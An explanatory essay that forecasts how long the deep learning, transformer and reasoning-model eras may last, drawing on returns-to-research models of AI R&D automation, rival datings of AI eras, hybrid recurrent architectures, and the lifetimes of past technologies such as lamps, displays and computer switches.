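# Forecasting how long the deep learning era will last from the lifetimes of past technologies

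## What would it mean for the deep learning regime to end?

Deep learning is a way of building software by training large neural networks on data. It has led artificial intelligence research since 2012, and the best-known AI systems of recent years, including ChatGPT, are built with it. One way to guess how much longer it will lead is to look at how long earlier technologies and AI methods led and how long their successors took to arrive. Forecasters have tried this for deep learning as a whole, for the transformer (the network design that has dominated since 2017) and for reasoning models, which date from 2024.

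The answer matters because most models of AI progress extrapolate from past returns to research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out when AI systems that do AI research would set off a self-sustaining acceleration, and assumes that a given percentage gain in technology always produces the same percentage gain in research power, however advanced the technology already is. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that AI progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if returns to research stayed where they are and no other bottleneck appeared. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, let the returns fall, but only smoothly. A change of regime could produce extreme outcomes in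 either direction, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they underrate such outcomes because they model neither a radical paradigm shift nor the exhaustion of the current paradigm.

### Neural networks, transformers and reasoning models

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units with weighted connections between them. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. Deep learning stacks the units in many layers, which learn which features of a raw image, sound or text matter. Previously, people had to identify these features by hand. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2024) gives the example of an MRI scan, which someone had to describe in terms such as "inflammation" before a learning program could use it.

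A transformer is a deep network that estimates how relevant each item in a sequence is to every other item. In "The chicken did not cross the road because it was wet", a transformer can link "it" to the road, or to the chicken if "wet" is replaced with "tired". Large language models are transformers that learn by predicting the next piece of text. A reasoning model is a language model trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, so that it works through a problem at length before answering.

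The three eras are nested, because most of today's reasoning models are transformers and transformers are deep networks. The reasoning-model era could end while the other two continue, but a method that replaced deep learning altogether would end all three.

### Regimes, lifetimes and S-curves

A regime is a period in which one family of methods leads a field and most progress comes from improving those methods. The idea draws heavily on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described long stretches of normal work within a shared "paradigm", broken by occasional revolutions. Dhar reads the history of AI this way. The economist Giovanni Dosi had already applied the term "paradigm" to technology in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), which argued that technical progress comes from the interaction of market demand and the push of new technology, and that neither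 explains it alone.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, describe a technological paradigm as the common platform on which scientists and engineers agree to do research. In magnetic storage, their example, firms competed for 30 years to make small, frequent improvements in a single measure, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk. Where no such agreement exists, Sood and colleagues expect effort to scatter and improvements to be rare.

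A regime's lifetime lasts from when it takes the lead until its displacement, when a different method takes over. This is often longer than the period in which it improves, because a method can stop improving and still lead for years if there is nothing better to replace it. The transition gap is the number of years from one regime's saturation to when its successor restores progress. The gap is negative if the successor arrives while the old method is still improving.

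Progress within a regime is usually pictured as an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. Richard Foster, a management consultant, popularised the S-curve in a 1986 book and suggested that maturing may be an innate feature of every technology. Sood and colleagues also collect less fatalistic explanations: systems may hit limits of scale or complexity, inventors may use up the promising combinations of known parts, or people may abandon a technology once others start to. Forecasters might find some warning in a technology's own record if it flattens because of a built-in limit, but if researchers leave for a rival, the date depends on the rival.

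Technological progress may also not follow an S-curve. Sood and colleagues compared S-curves and exponential laws with their own model, in which performance jumps, stays flat for a while and jumps again. Their model predicted better across 25 technologies in six markets. A flat stretch may therefore be only a long wait before the next jump. This makes it hard to infer saturation from a fitted curve, as *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) does with the length of task that AI models can complete.

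### Returns to research effort

Most of these models carry forward the returns to research effort, which measure how much AI software improves for a given increase in research input. "Software" here covers everything except the hardware, including network designs, training methods and data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines the returns parameter, r, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose a field has done 1,000 researcher-years of work and does 1,000 more. If software efficiency doubles 1.2 times in that time, r is 1.2, and the software becomes 2 to the power 1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient.

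Behind the definition stands a standard equation from growth economics. In the version that the research group Epoch AI uses in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, with A for software efficiency and E for research effort, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here θ is a constant, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort helps when many people work at once. The returns parameter r is λ divided by β. If software and effort both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side must stay constant, which requires β times the growth rate of software to equal λ times the growth rate of effort. So r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, and researchers can estimate it from past data.

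As long as people do the research, progress doesn't change abruptly at any particular value of r. Low returns just mean that progress takes more researchers. If effort doubles every year, an r of 0.7 still gives 0.7 doublings of software a year. Epoch AI quotes an r of about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole, which has kept growing.

Once AI systems do the research, better software adds research effort, and the value 1 separates progress that slows from progress that accelerates. Eth and Davidson show why with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The two researchers then need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. The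 workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half, each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, if we ignore the losses from many researchers working in parallel. If the first takes a month, the next four take the following times.

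| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Second to fifth doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 27, 24, 22, 19 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 19, 12, 8, 5 |

The estimates of r are close to the threshold of 1, so a new regime with slightly better or worse returns could change whether the acceleration occurs. Epoch AI finds an r of 0.83 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of the work that went into it. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, and Davidson and Houlden estimate a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli separates gains in efficiency from gains in the range of tasks AI can do, and requires both to be fast enough. The estimated efficiency returns are 1.07, and the acceleration occurs in 49% of simulated cases.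 Automation is not remote either. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

A constant r also rules out an end to progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that standard models treat diminishing returns as scale-free, so diminishing returns alone can never stop progress. Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling by subtracting a fixed amount from r at every doubling until it reaches zero. This models a gradual decline towards the ultimate limits of software, but not a particular family of methods that stops yielding progress well short of those limits.

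It is also unclear how much the measured values of r already reflect regime changes. Eth and Davidson count ideas for whole new paradigms as software, so an r estimated over a long enough period averages over the shifts within it. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume a constant rate of software progress because they can estimate little more than an average from their data, and they acknowledge that reasoning models may have sped it up. Such an average is of little use for estimating returns late in a regime or just after a new one begins.

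### Four different endings

Someone who predicts that deep learning will end by 2035 could mean any of four things: displacement by a better method, saturation, absorption into something larger, or a halt in the growth of inputs such as computing power. These events can happen years apart, or one can happen without the others, so nobody can score the prediction until the forecaster says which one they mean.

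A new method can displace an old one before the old one has failed. Makers of cathode-ray monitors were competing on screen resolution when liquid-crystal monitors arrived and offered compactness, on which the older monitors had hardly competed. Sood and colleagues argue that makers of an old technology then start chasing the new quality, which slows improvement on the original one. If they are right, the rival's arrival causes the slowdown, and a forecaster waiting for saturation as an early warning would see it too late. Eth and Davidson sketch a version for AI in which automated researchers have plenty of ideas but a fixed stock of chips. Because training uses so much computing power, they might drop it altogether and go back to designing systems explicitly. Deep learning would then lose its lead even if it could still be improved.

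Saturation without displacement is common in computing. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds, which found that close to half of the classes had seen practically no gain in efficiency over several decades on problems with large amounts of data. People kept using the existing algorithms in those classes. About a quarter of the classes had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

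In AI, the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s saturated and were then displaced. These programs applied if-then rules that engineers had drawn from human specialists. According to Dhar, extracting the rules could take years or even decades, and rules that made sense individually produced nonsense in large collections. From the late 1980s, machine learning took over, helped by better databases and then the internet. Expert systems stalled because of problems with the method itself, while much of what made machine learning workable came from outside that method, so saturation and displacement did not have to happen at the same time.

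A method is absorbed when it stops being used on its own and becomes part of another method. Ho and Whitfill mention residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The transformer's use of them draws heavily on work in computer vision, and they are now a standard part of language models. Something similar has happened to a whole regime. Search through possible moves dominated the first generation of AI research, and decades later AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, combined search with deep networks. Search was still a working technique, though no longer the field's leading idea. A future system might likewise use neural networks for perception and language and a very different method for planning, and two careful judges could disagree about whether deep learning had ended.

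Progress can stall when inputs stop growing, even if the method is as productive as ever. Suppose a field's cumulative research effort has been doubling every year, and its yearly effort then stays fixed at the present level. The next doubling of cumulative effort takes about 1.4 years, the one after it 2.9 and the third 5.8. Software progress would flatten even if r stayed at 1.2 throughout, and an observer who saw only the results would probably conclude that the method was saturated.

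Growth in computing power shows no sign of such a halt. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that new global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. In *Our latest work*, it estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with compute spending growing fourfold a year. Text is scarcer, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, however, developers already work around the shortage with synthetic data and problems whose answers a computer can check.

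Inputs and returns are hard to separate in practice because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because larger computers let researchers try algorithms that were previously impractical. Eth and Davidson estimate from the historical record that r is roughly 1 to 4, but they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of hardware stops growing. In that case, r could fall below 1 without any change in the method.

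## How old are the deep learning, transformer and reasoning-model eras?

The deep learning era starts in the autumn of 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in recognising what photographs show. With five guesses per photograph, AlexNet failed on about 15% of them and the runner-up on about 26%. The transformer era starts in June 2017, when "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer as a way to translate text. The reasoning-model era starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first version of o1. The ages below run to 6 December 2026.

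| Era | Starting event | Start | Age in years | Years since previous start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | AlexNet wins ImageNet | Autumn 2012 | 14.2 | – |
| Transformers | "Attention Is All You Need" | June 2017 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1 | September 2024 | 2.2 | 7.3 |

These dates mark first results, but a method often takes the lead only later. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the transformer first overtook older networks in machine translation and then became the standard design for language models. The transformer is a year younger if counted from OpenAI's first GPT model, in June 2018, and more than five years younger if counted from ChatGPT, in November 2022. The publication date is exact and easy to agree on, but it probably overstates how long transformers have led AI as a whole.

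### Rival datings

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the ages of AI methods to forecast their successors. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, transformers to 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback to 2022 and reasoning models to 2024. Including the 2022 start lowers the average gap between starts from 7.0 years to 4.7, though it doesn't change the age of any other era. Estimates of the wait for the next method that are based on past gaps therefore depend heavily on which advances are listed.

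In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) dated the eras by the computing power used to train more than 100 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Until about 2010, that computing power doubled every 21 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. It then began to double in less than six months. The pace clearly changed, but the date of the change is uncertain because the series has no visible jump. The new doubling time is 5.6 months if the era starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012.

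Sevilla and colleagues' third era begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, when large companies started training some models on 10 to 100 times as much computing power as everyone else. They are not confident in the line between these models and the rest, which they first drew by intuition. They mark no new era in 2017, when the transformer was introduced. The transformer was the most important change of method in the period, but it had no obvious effect on how fast training runs grew.

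Ilya Sutskever, an author of the AlexNet paper and a co-founder of OpenAI, divides the deep learning era by how researchers spent their time. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies put more and more data and computing power into one method, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. He expects a return to research, "just with big computers", and says all of these dates are approximate. The release of o1 does not start a new age in this scheme, because Sutskever regards the move from pre-training to reinforcement learning as a change from one type of scaling to another.

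| Dating | Starts | Age at the end of 2026, by calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 2010, 2017, 2022, 2024 | 16, 9, 4, 2 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010 or 2012, 2015 | 16 or 14, 11 |
| Sutskever, interviewed by Patel | 2012, 2020, 2025 | 14, 6, 1 |

Estimates of deep learning's age are nearly the same whoever makes them, but estimates of the newest era's age range from 1 year to 11. They differ partly because the compute data stop in 2022 and partly because one of the three schemes tracks inventions, another inputs and the third habits of research. A list of inventions like Alexander's is the closest fit for forecasting how long a method will last. Sutskever's ages would better suit a forecast of returns, since returns could fall at the end of an age of scaling even if the method remained in use.

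### Eras inside eras

Each of these eras builds on the one before it, whereas houses that switched to electric lamps no longer needed gas for lighting. A reasoning model still needs a transformer that has first learned to predict text, because otherwise it would produce hardly any correct answers to reward. Transformers learn as AlexNet did, by small adjustments to their weights. Alexander describes the methods as an evolutionary tree, in which all of today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor and are only distantly related to other kinds of neural network.

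AlexNet's success led computer vision researchers to abandon the hand-designed features they had relied on. The transformer displaced recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time and carry forward a running summary. The best known of these, the LSTM (long short-term memory), was also a deep learning method. o1 did not replace any network design. The transformer itself has changed little since it was introduced. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds GPT-2, from 2019, surprisingly similar in structure to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, which came out five or six years later.

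All three eras were still running when the data end, so they are censored cases, and the gaps in the first table are not lifetimes. Deep learning continued after the transformer arrived 4.7 years in, and transformers continued after reasoning models arrived 7.3 years later. The eras also overlap, because every year in which transformers survived was also a year in which deep learning survived, so they are not independent observations. A forecaster who averages the three ages, or treats them as a sample, counts some years two or three times.

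### Which starts changed the returns?

Of the three possible starting points, the transformer has the best evidence of a change in returns, at least in the return on computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had reduced the computation needed to train language models. They measured compute-equivalent gain, the number of times more computation an old method needs to match a new one. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated from published models that the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to account for it.

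Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern transformer and swapped its parts, one at a time, for older ones. Most of the parts mattered little. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, made training 17% more efficient, and newer schedules for the speed of learning added less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Four improvements measured separately should have multiplied to a 3.4-fold gain, but reversing all four at once made only a 1.3-fold difference. The researchers compare swapping in older parts to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the test exaggerates how much engines have improved.

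Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and measured the loss, which is a model's error in predicting text. Some error is unavoidable, because text is never fully predictable. In each family the avoidable part followed a power law:

avoidable loss = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation, A is a constant and α sets how steeply the loss falls. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Ten times the computation cuts the LSTM's avoidable error by 14% and the transformer's by 19%, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The advantage was about sixfold in the smallest experiments, and they extrapolate it to 352-fold at the size of a large training run in 2023. A transformer with four of its parts reverted to older versions had an α of 0.089, so the newer versions barely changed the slope.

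Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, contributed a factor of 3.7 at that size, and improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, or 11.7 doublings of efficiency. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 8.5 of those doublings. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930.

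The extrapolation is the weak point. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay on the first version, found the scale argument persuasive but called an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic. The revised paper tests a difference between the two slopes that is 25% smaller or larger than measured, which gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860. Researchers have also spent years tuning transformers at scale and very little time tuning large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The transformer's place as the largest single source of progress looks much more certain than the figure of 352.

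If the result is right, the invention that starts an era can keep producing measured progress for years without further inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that differ only in the computation spent on them. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. This complicates the returns parameter r, because researchers may credit recent effort with gains that came from running a 2017 invention on larger computers.

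An August 2026 reply, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, quantifies the problem using the first version of the paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in computing power, but would have risen only 155-fold if computing power had stayed at a modest fixed level. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. The reply also suggests that the transformer era contains a second change of slope. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text, with a fixed twofold gain. Two other studies found gains of seven and 20 times, and in both the gain grew with scale.

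Better data are the main rival explanation. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and a co-author combined model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 with text collections from different years, and trained small models on the combinations. Over the period, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, which are yearly gains of 51% and 24%. The experiment covers only the transformer era, so it can't test how much the transformer itself contributed, but the results fit the picture of slow refinement in design after 2017. Patel adds that much of the design work was meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't show.

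The evidence about the start of deep learning concerns inputs more than returns. Computing power began to grow several times faster, presumably because it had become worth buying. Progress was also quick once the era was under way. An OpenAI study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. But there is no equivalent figure for the methods AlexNet displaced, so nobody can tell from this how much the rate of progress changed in 2012.

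Reasoning models brought a clear jump in ability. Ho and a co-author estimate that it was equivalent to using ten times more pre-training computation, though reasoning models cost more to run. METR, an evaluation organisation, found that the length of tasks models can complete also began to grow faster around 2024. It is less clear whether reasoning training also changed the rate of improvement. Forethought expects the benefits of this training to grow with scale, since small models succeed too rarely to learn much from rewards, but finds no study that measures the relationship cleanly.

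Changes of slope are also hard to recognise when they happen, because a new era can begin with little compute. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and Sutskever recalls that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. At that scale, a method with a better slope may look only slightly better than its rivals, or even worse, so the next era could already have begun without anyone noticing.

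### Do hybrid models still belong to the transformer era?

Several leading models of 2026 use recurrence again. A standard attention layer compares every token, or piece of text, with all the tokens before it, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. The layer must also keep a record of every token. The newer recurrent layers keep a summary of fixed size instead. In one configuration that Merrill and colleagues compare, a common type of attention layer needs 128 megabytes of memory for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while a recurrent layer needs 1 megabyte. But a fixed-size summary loses detail, so recurrent networks are worse at copying or recalling exact passages. Hybrid models use mostly recurrent layers and keep some attention layers to look up earlier text.

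The most prominent example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 and which was the strongest open model at its release. Of the 93 layers that process text, 69 use a form of recurrence and 24 use attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, released in November, limits the 24 attention layers to selecting at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token, so no layer attends to the whole of a long text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but this figure includes gains from better data and training methods, and the share due to the hybrid design is unknown.

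Olmo Hybrid allows a cleaner comparison. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and their collaborators replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in the design of Olmo 3, an open transformer with seven billion parameters, with recurrent layers, and kept the rest of the recipe as close as they could. The hybrid needed 49% less training text to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 35% less to reach the same loss on web text. It therefore used training text between 1.5 and two times as efficiently.

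Later stages of training erased part of this lead. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model, writes in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that after them the hybrid was better than Olmo 3 on knowledge but worse on extended reasoning. Immature software also made reinforcement learning more expensive. These look like adjustment problems, and Kimi K3 shows that a hybrid can be a strong reasoning model. Lambert guesses there is about an even chance that one of the three leading closed models already uses recurrence in this way.

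Experts classify hybrid models differently. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes K3 as a transformer, while Merrill and colleagues list hybrids among the "non-transformer language models". In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Raschka calls Kimi Linear, the small model on which K3 is based, a transformer with recurrent-style components. He calls some other hybrids recurrent models with transformer-style components, but grants that they might all form one category. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano is harder to classify than K3 because only six of its 52 layers use attention, according to Raschka's *Hybrid attention*.

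For now, it seems better to count the hybrids as transformers. Their recurrent layers replace some attention layers, and the rest of the design carries over. The gain is also modest for a change of era. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer beat the LSTM several hundredfold at the scale of 2023 training runs. Olmo Hybrid's training run was larger, but its gain was at most twofold. However, Lambert reports that in Olmo's smaller tests, a network with no attention at all beat the standard transformer, though it lost to the hybrid. If that holds for larger models, attention may be just one useful component among several.

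A stricter judge, who counts a model as a transformer only if it relies mainly on attention, could say that the transformer had lost its lead among open models by July 2026, when it was about nine years old. The outcome of a public bet on whether a "transformer-like" model will still lead on 1 January 2027 may also depend on which definition is used.

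## How long did technologies in other fields last before a successor arrived?

In six markets for lamps, screens and other hardware, the median gap between one new technology and the next was 20 years. Sood and colleagues collected introduction dates for the 25 technologies on which they tested their forecasting model, and subtracting each date from the next one in the same market gives 19 gaps.

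| Market | Technologies and years of introduction | Entry gaps in years |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Incandescent 1879, arc discharge 1908, gas discharge 1932, LED 1965, microwave 1989 | 29, 24, 33, 24 |
| Computer memory | Magnetic 1937, optical 1982, magneto-optical 1986, holographic 2002, semiconductor 2002 | 45, 4, 16, 0 |
| Displays | Cathode-ray tube 1929, liquid crystal 1967, organic LED 1971, plasma 1984, liquid crystal on silicon 2004 | 38, 4, 13, 20 |
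| Printers | Dot matrix 1953, inkjet 1975, laser 1976, thermal 1979 | 22, 1, 3 |
| Data transfer | Copper and aluminium wire 1962, fibre optics 1977, wireless 1982 | 15, 5 |
| Car batteries | Galvanic cell 1780, fuel cell 1838, flow cell 1980 | 58, 142 |

The gaps range from 0 to 142 years, and only about half are between 5 and 30 years. The mean is 26 years, or 20 without the longest gap.

These gaps are long partly because the definition of a new technology is strict. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, counts a technology as new only if it rests on a different scientific principle. A tungsten filament therefore counts as an improvement to the incandescent lamp, and a compact fluorescent bulb as an improvement to the fluorescent lamp. Lithium-ion batteries took the lead in electric cars in the 2000s, but they have no entry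 of their own because they are galvanic cells, like the lead-acid batteries before them. By the same standard, the transformer would probably be an improvement to neural networks, so the table is a closer match for deep learning as a whole than for transformers or reasoning models.

The dates are also uncertain. Sood and Tellis date LED lighting to 1971, six years later than the table does, and that change alone lowers the median gap from 20 years to 18. They date a technology from the year a company first sold a product based on it, even if laboratories had known the principle for decades. The AI eras, by contrast, are dated from first results.

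New technologies seem to arrive faster than they used to, but some of the difference arises because the table leaves out gaps that were still open when the data ended in 2009. The eight gaps that began before 1960 have a median of 35.5 years, and the 11 that began later have a median of five. A gap that began in 1982 could enter the table only if it closed within 27 years. The omitted gaps include those for thermal printing, which had gone 30 years without a successor in the data, flow batteries (29 years) and wireless transmission (27 years). Counting these censored cases raises the overall median by a few years.

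### Why a new entry is not a displacement

An entry gap measures how long a rival took to appear, and the old technology often kept its lead long after that. Liquid-crystal displays went on sale 38 years after cathode-ray tubes but did not offer a sharper picture until 1996. Cathode-ray tubes then regained the lead in sharpness for a few years and lost it for good in 2001, 72 years after their introduction, which is nearly twice the entry gap.

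Many new technologies never take the lead. Sood and Tellis followed 36 technologies in seven markets, including music recording and painkillers, for an average of 50 years each. They compared the technologies on one main measure per market, such as light per watt or dots per square inch. Only 55% overtook the leading technology on that measure. Twelve of the 18 technologies introduced after 1960 did so, compared with eight of the 18 older ones, even though the older ones had more time.

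A successor to deep learning might well perform worse than deep learning at first, as the section on the ages of the AI eras explained. Seventeen of the 36 technologies performed worse than the leader when they entered the market, and only six of those ever passed it. Sood and Tellis estimate that a newcomer's chance of taking the lead is greatest in its early years and falls steeply after about 25 years.

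Some technologies regained the lead after being overtaken. Besides the contest between cathode-ray and liquid-crystal displays, Sood and Tellis found four cases in which the lead switched more than once, two in computer memory and two in lighting. Gas-discharge lamps did not improve for many years, and arc-discharge lamps passed them. After almost two decades, gas-discharge lamps improved sharply and regained the lead.

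Buyers may also stay with a technology after another outperforms it. Incandescent lamps outsold more efficient kinds for decades. When a new technology helped a different firm become the market leader, the firm typically did so about ten years after the technology took the lead in performance. Price probably explains some of the delay, because 88% of the technologies that entered with worse performance than the leader also cost more. Sood and Tellis had few price data, but they repeated the comparison for printers using resolution per dollar. Inkjet printers were the only technology to take the lead on that measure. They passed dot-matrix printers in 1987, about 12 years after their introduction.

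The median entry gap of 20 years is therefore closer to a minimum than to a good estimate of a regime's lifetime, because a successor enters before it displaces the old regime and may never displace it.

### How long technologies waited between improvements

Sood and colleagues also measured how long each technology went without improving, which is a much shorter time. The median of their estimates for the 25 technologies is 4.5 years. Incandescent lamps averaged 19.7 years between improvements, liquid-crystal displays 3.3 and fibre optics 1.9. A typical improvement raised the efficiency of incandescent lamps by about 12%, but made fibre optics almost nine times as fast.

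These estimates come from Sood and colleagues' own forecasting model, known as step-and-wait. One part of the model predicts the size of the next jump in performance and another predicts the wait before it. Both combine a technology's own history with the histories of the others. If we leave out market conditions, the formula for the wait reduces to a weighted average:

expected next wait = (w × m + n × t) / (w + n)

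Here m is the average wait across all technologies, t is the technology's own average so far, n is the number of waits already observed, and w sets how much weight m gets. If m is five years and w is 2, a technology that has had two waits averaging 15 years is forecast to have its next improvement after ten years. After eight such waits, the forecast rises to 13 years, because there is more reason to trust the technology's own record. For a new technology, n is zero, so the forecast is m.

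The full model adjusts this forecast for the technology's age, its order of entry, the number of competing technologies and its past pattern of improvement. Technologies that entered later improved in larger, more frequent steps. Those with more competitors improved in smaller, less frequent steps, which fits the idea that competing technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers.

To test the model, Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of data, 2005 to 2009, and tried to predict them. The errors below are converted from their logarithmic scale. The logistic, Bass and Gompertz models are three versions of the S-curve.

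| Model | Typical error from past performance alone | Typical error with the added factors |
|---|---|---|
| Step and wait | 22% | 14% |
| No change at all | 27% | – |
| Logistic | 31% | 36% |
| Bass | 32% | 75% |
| Gompertz | 36% | 38% |
| Exponential | 57% | 35% |

The step-and-wait model did best. The second row shows that when the models used only past performance, assuming no change for five years gave more accurate forecasts than any of the three S-curves. The step-and-wait model's lead depends partly on how errors are measured. When Sood and colleagues scaled each error to the progress the technology had already made, the full step-and-wait model only tied with the logistic, Gompertz and exponential curves. It was also the most accurate model, or tied for first, for just ten of the 25 technologies.

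Someone who concluded from five years without improvement that a technology had saturated would often have been wrong about displays or printers, and almost always wrong about incandescent lamps. The data somewhat exaggerate these plateaus because they include only the best product on sale each year, not progress inside laboratories.

### What happened after a breakthrough

A new technology usually comes in several competing versions at first. Anderson and Tushman's *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990) studies how industries settle on one, covering cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. In their account, a breakthrough opens an "era of ferment", in which rival designs compete until one becomes the standard, or dominant design. Small improvements then follow until the next breakthrough starts the cycle again.

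A single standard generally emerged in these industries unless patents prevented it. The original breakthrough never became the standard, and the version that did performed worse than the best available at the time. Sales peaked only after the standard emerged. The transformer roughly fits this pattern. The 2017 version used two linked networks to translate text, but most language models since have followed the simpler one-network design that OpenAI adopted in 2018.

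The length of the unsettled period depended on how the breakthrough affected existing skills. Anderson and Tushman had predicted that the period would be longer when a breakthrough made those skills obsolete than when it built on them, and that it would get shorter with each further breakthrough that built on them. If this holds for AI, a successor that still used neural networks and graphics chips should become standard faster than one that required researchers to learn a different field.

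Most of the technical progress in the three industries took place during the unsettled periods, which suggests that progress in AI could also be fast during a change of regime. But the unsettled period starts when the breakthrough arrives, so we can't use its length to estimate any transition gap before it.

Dominant designs can also end without a single successor. A 1999 study by Frenken, Saviotti and Trommetter, whose results are listed in Murmann and Frenken's *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (2006), covered four products. Helicopters and microcomputers settled on a standard design. Aircraft had one only from 1933 to 1942 and motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949, after which designs became more varied as manufacturers served a wider range of uses. These two designs dominated for nine and 12 years, about as long as the transformer has lasted so far. AI could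 split in the same way, with different methods leading in language, robotics and science.

Murmann and Frenken's main criticism of studies of dominant designs is that they measure different things. Some track a whole product, such as a computer, and others track a part, such as its disk drive. Murmann and Frenken propose treating a product as a hierarchy of systems, subsystems and components, each with its own cycle of competing designs and standards. A part can change several times while the overall design stays the same. The nested AI eras have the same structure, and a lifetime measured at one level is a poor guide to lifetimes at another.

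### From relays to integrated circuits

The history of computing hardware shows the risk of extrapolating from a few quick changes. Between 1941 and 1961, engineers built computers with four different kinds of switch.

| Type of switch | Early computer that used it | Years until the next type |
|---|---|---|
| Relays | Konrad Zuse's Z3, 1941 | 4 |
| Vacuum tubes | ENIAC, 1945 | 8 |
| Separate transistors | University of Manchester prototype, 1953 | 8 |
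| Integrated circuits | Texas Instruments demonstration computer, 1961 | More than 65 so far |

The first three gaps average less than seven years. A forecaster in 1961 who extrapolated from them would have predicted a successor to the integrated circuit by about 1968. But the integrated circuit is still the dominant technology. Most of the improvement in computing since then has come from fitting more and smaller transistors onto each chip.

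Dating vacuum-tube computing from Colossus, a British code-breaking machine running by early 1944, would shorten the first gap by more than a year. Under the stricter definition, the last change, to integrated circuits, would not count as a new technology, because an integrated circuit consists of transistors made together on one piece of material. The transistor's run would then be 73 years. In either case, the final regime has lasted about eight times as long as the longest one before it.

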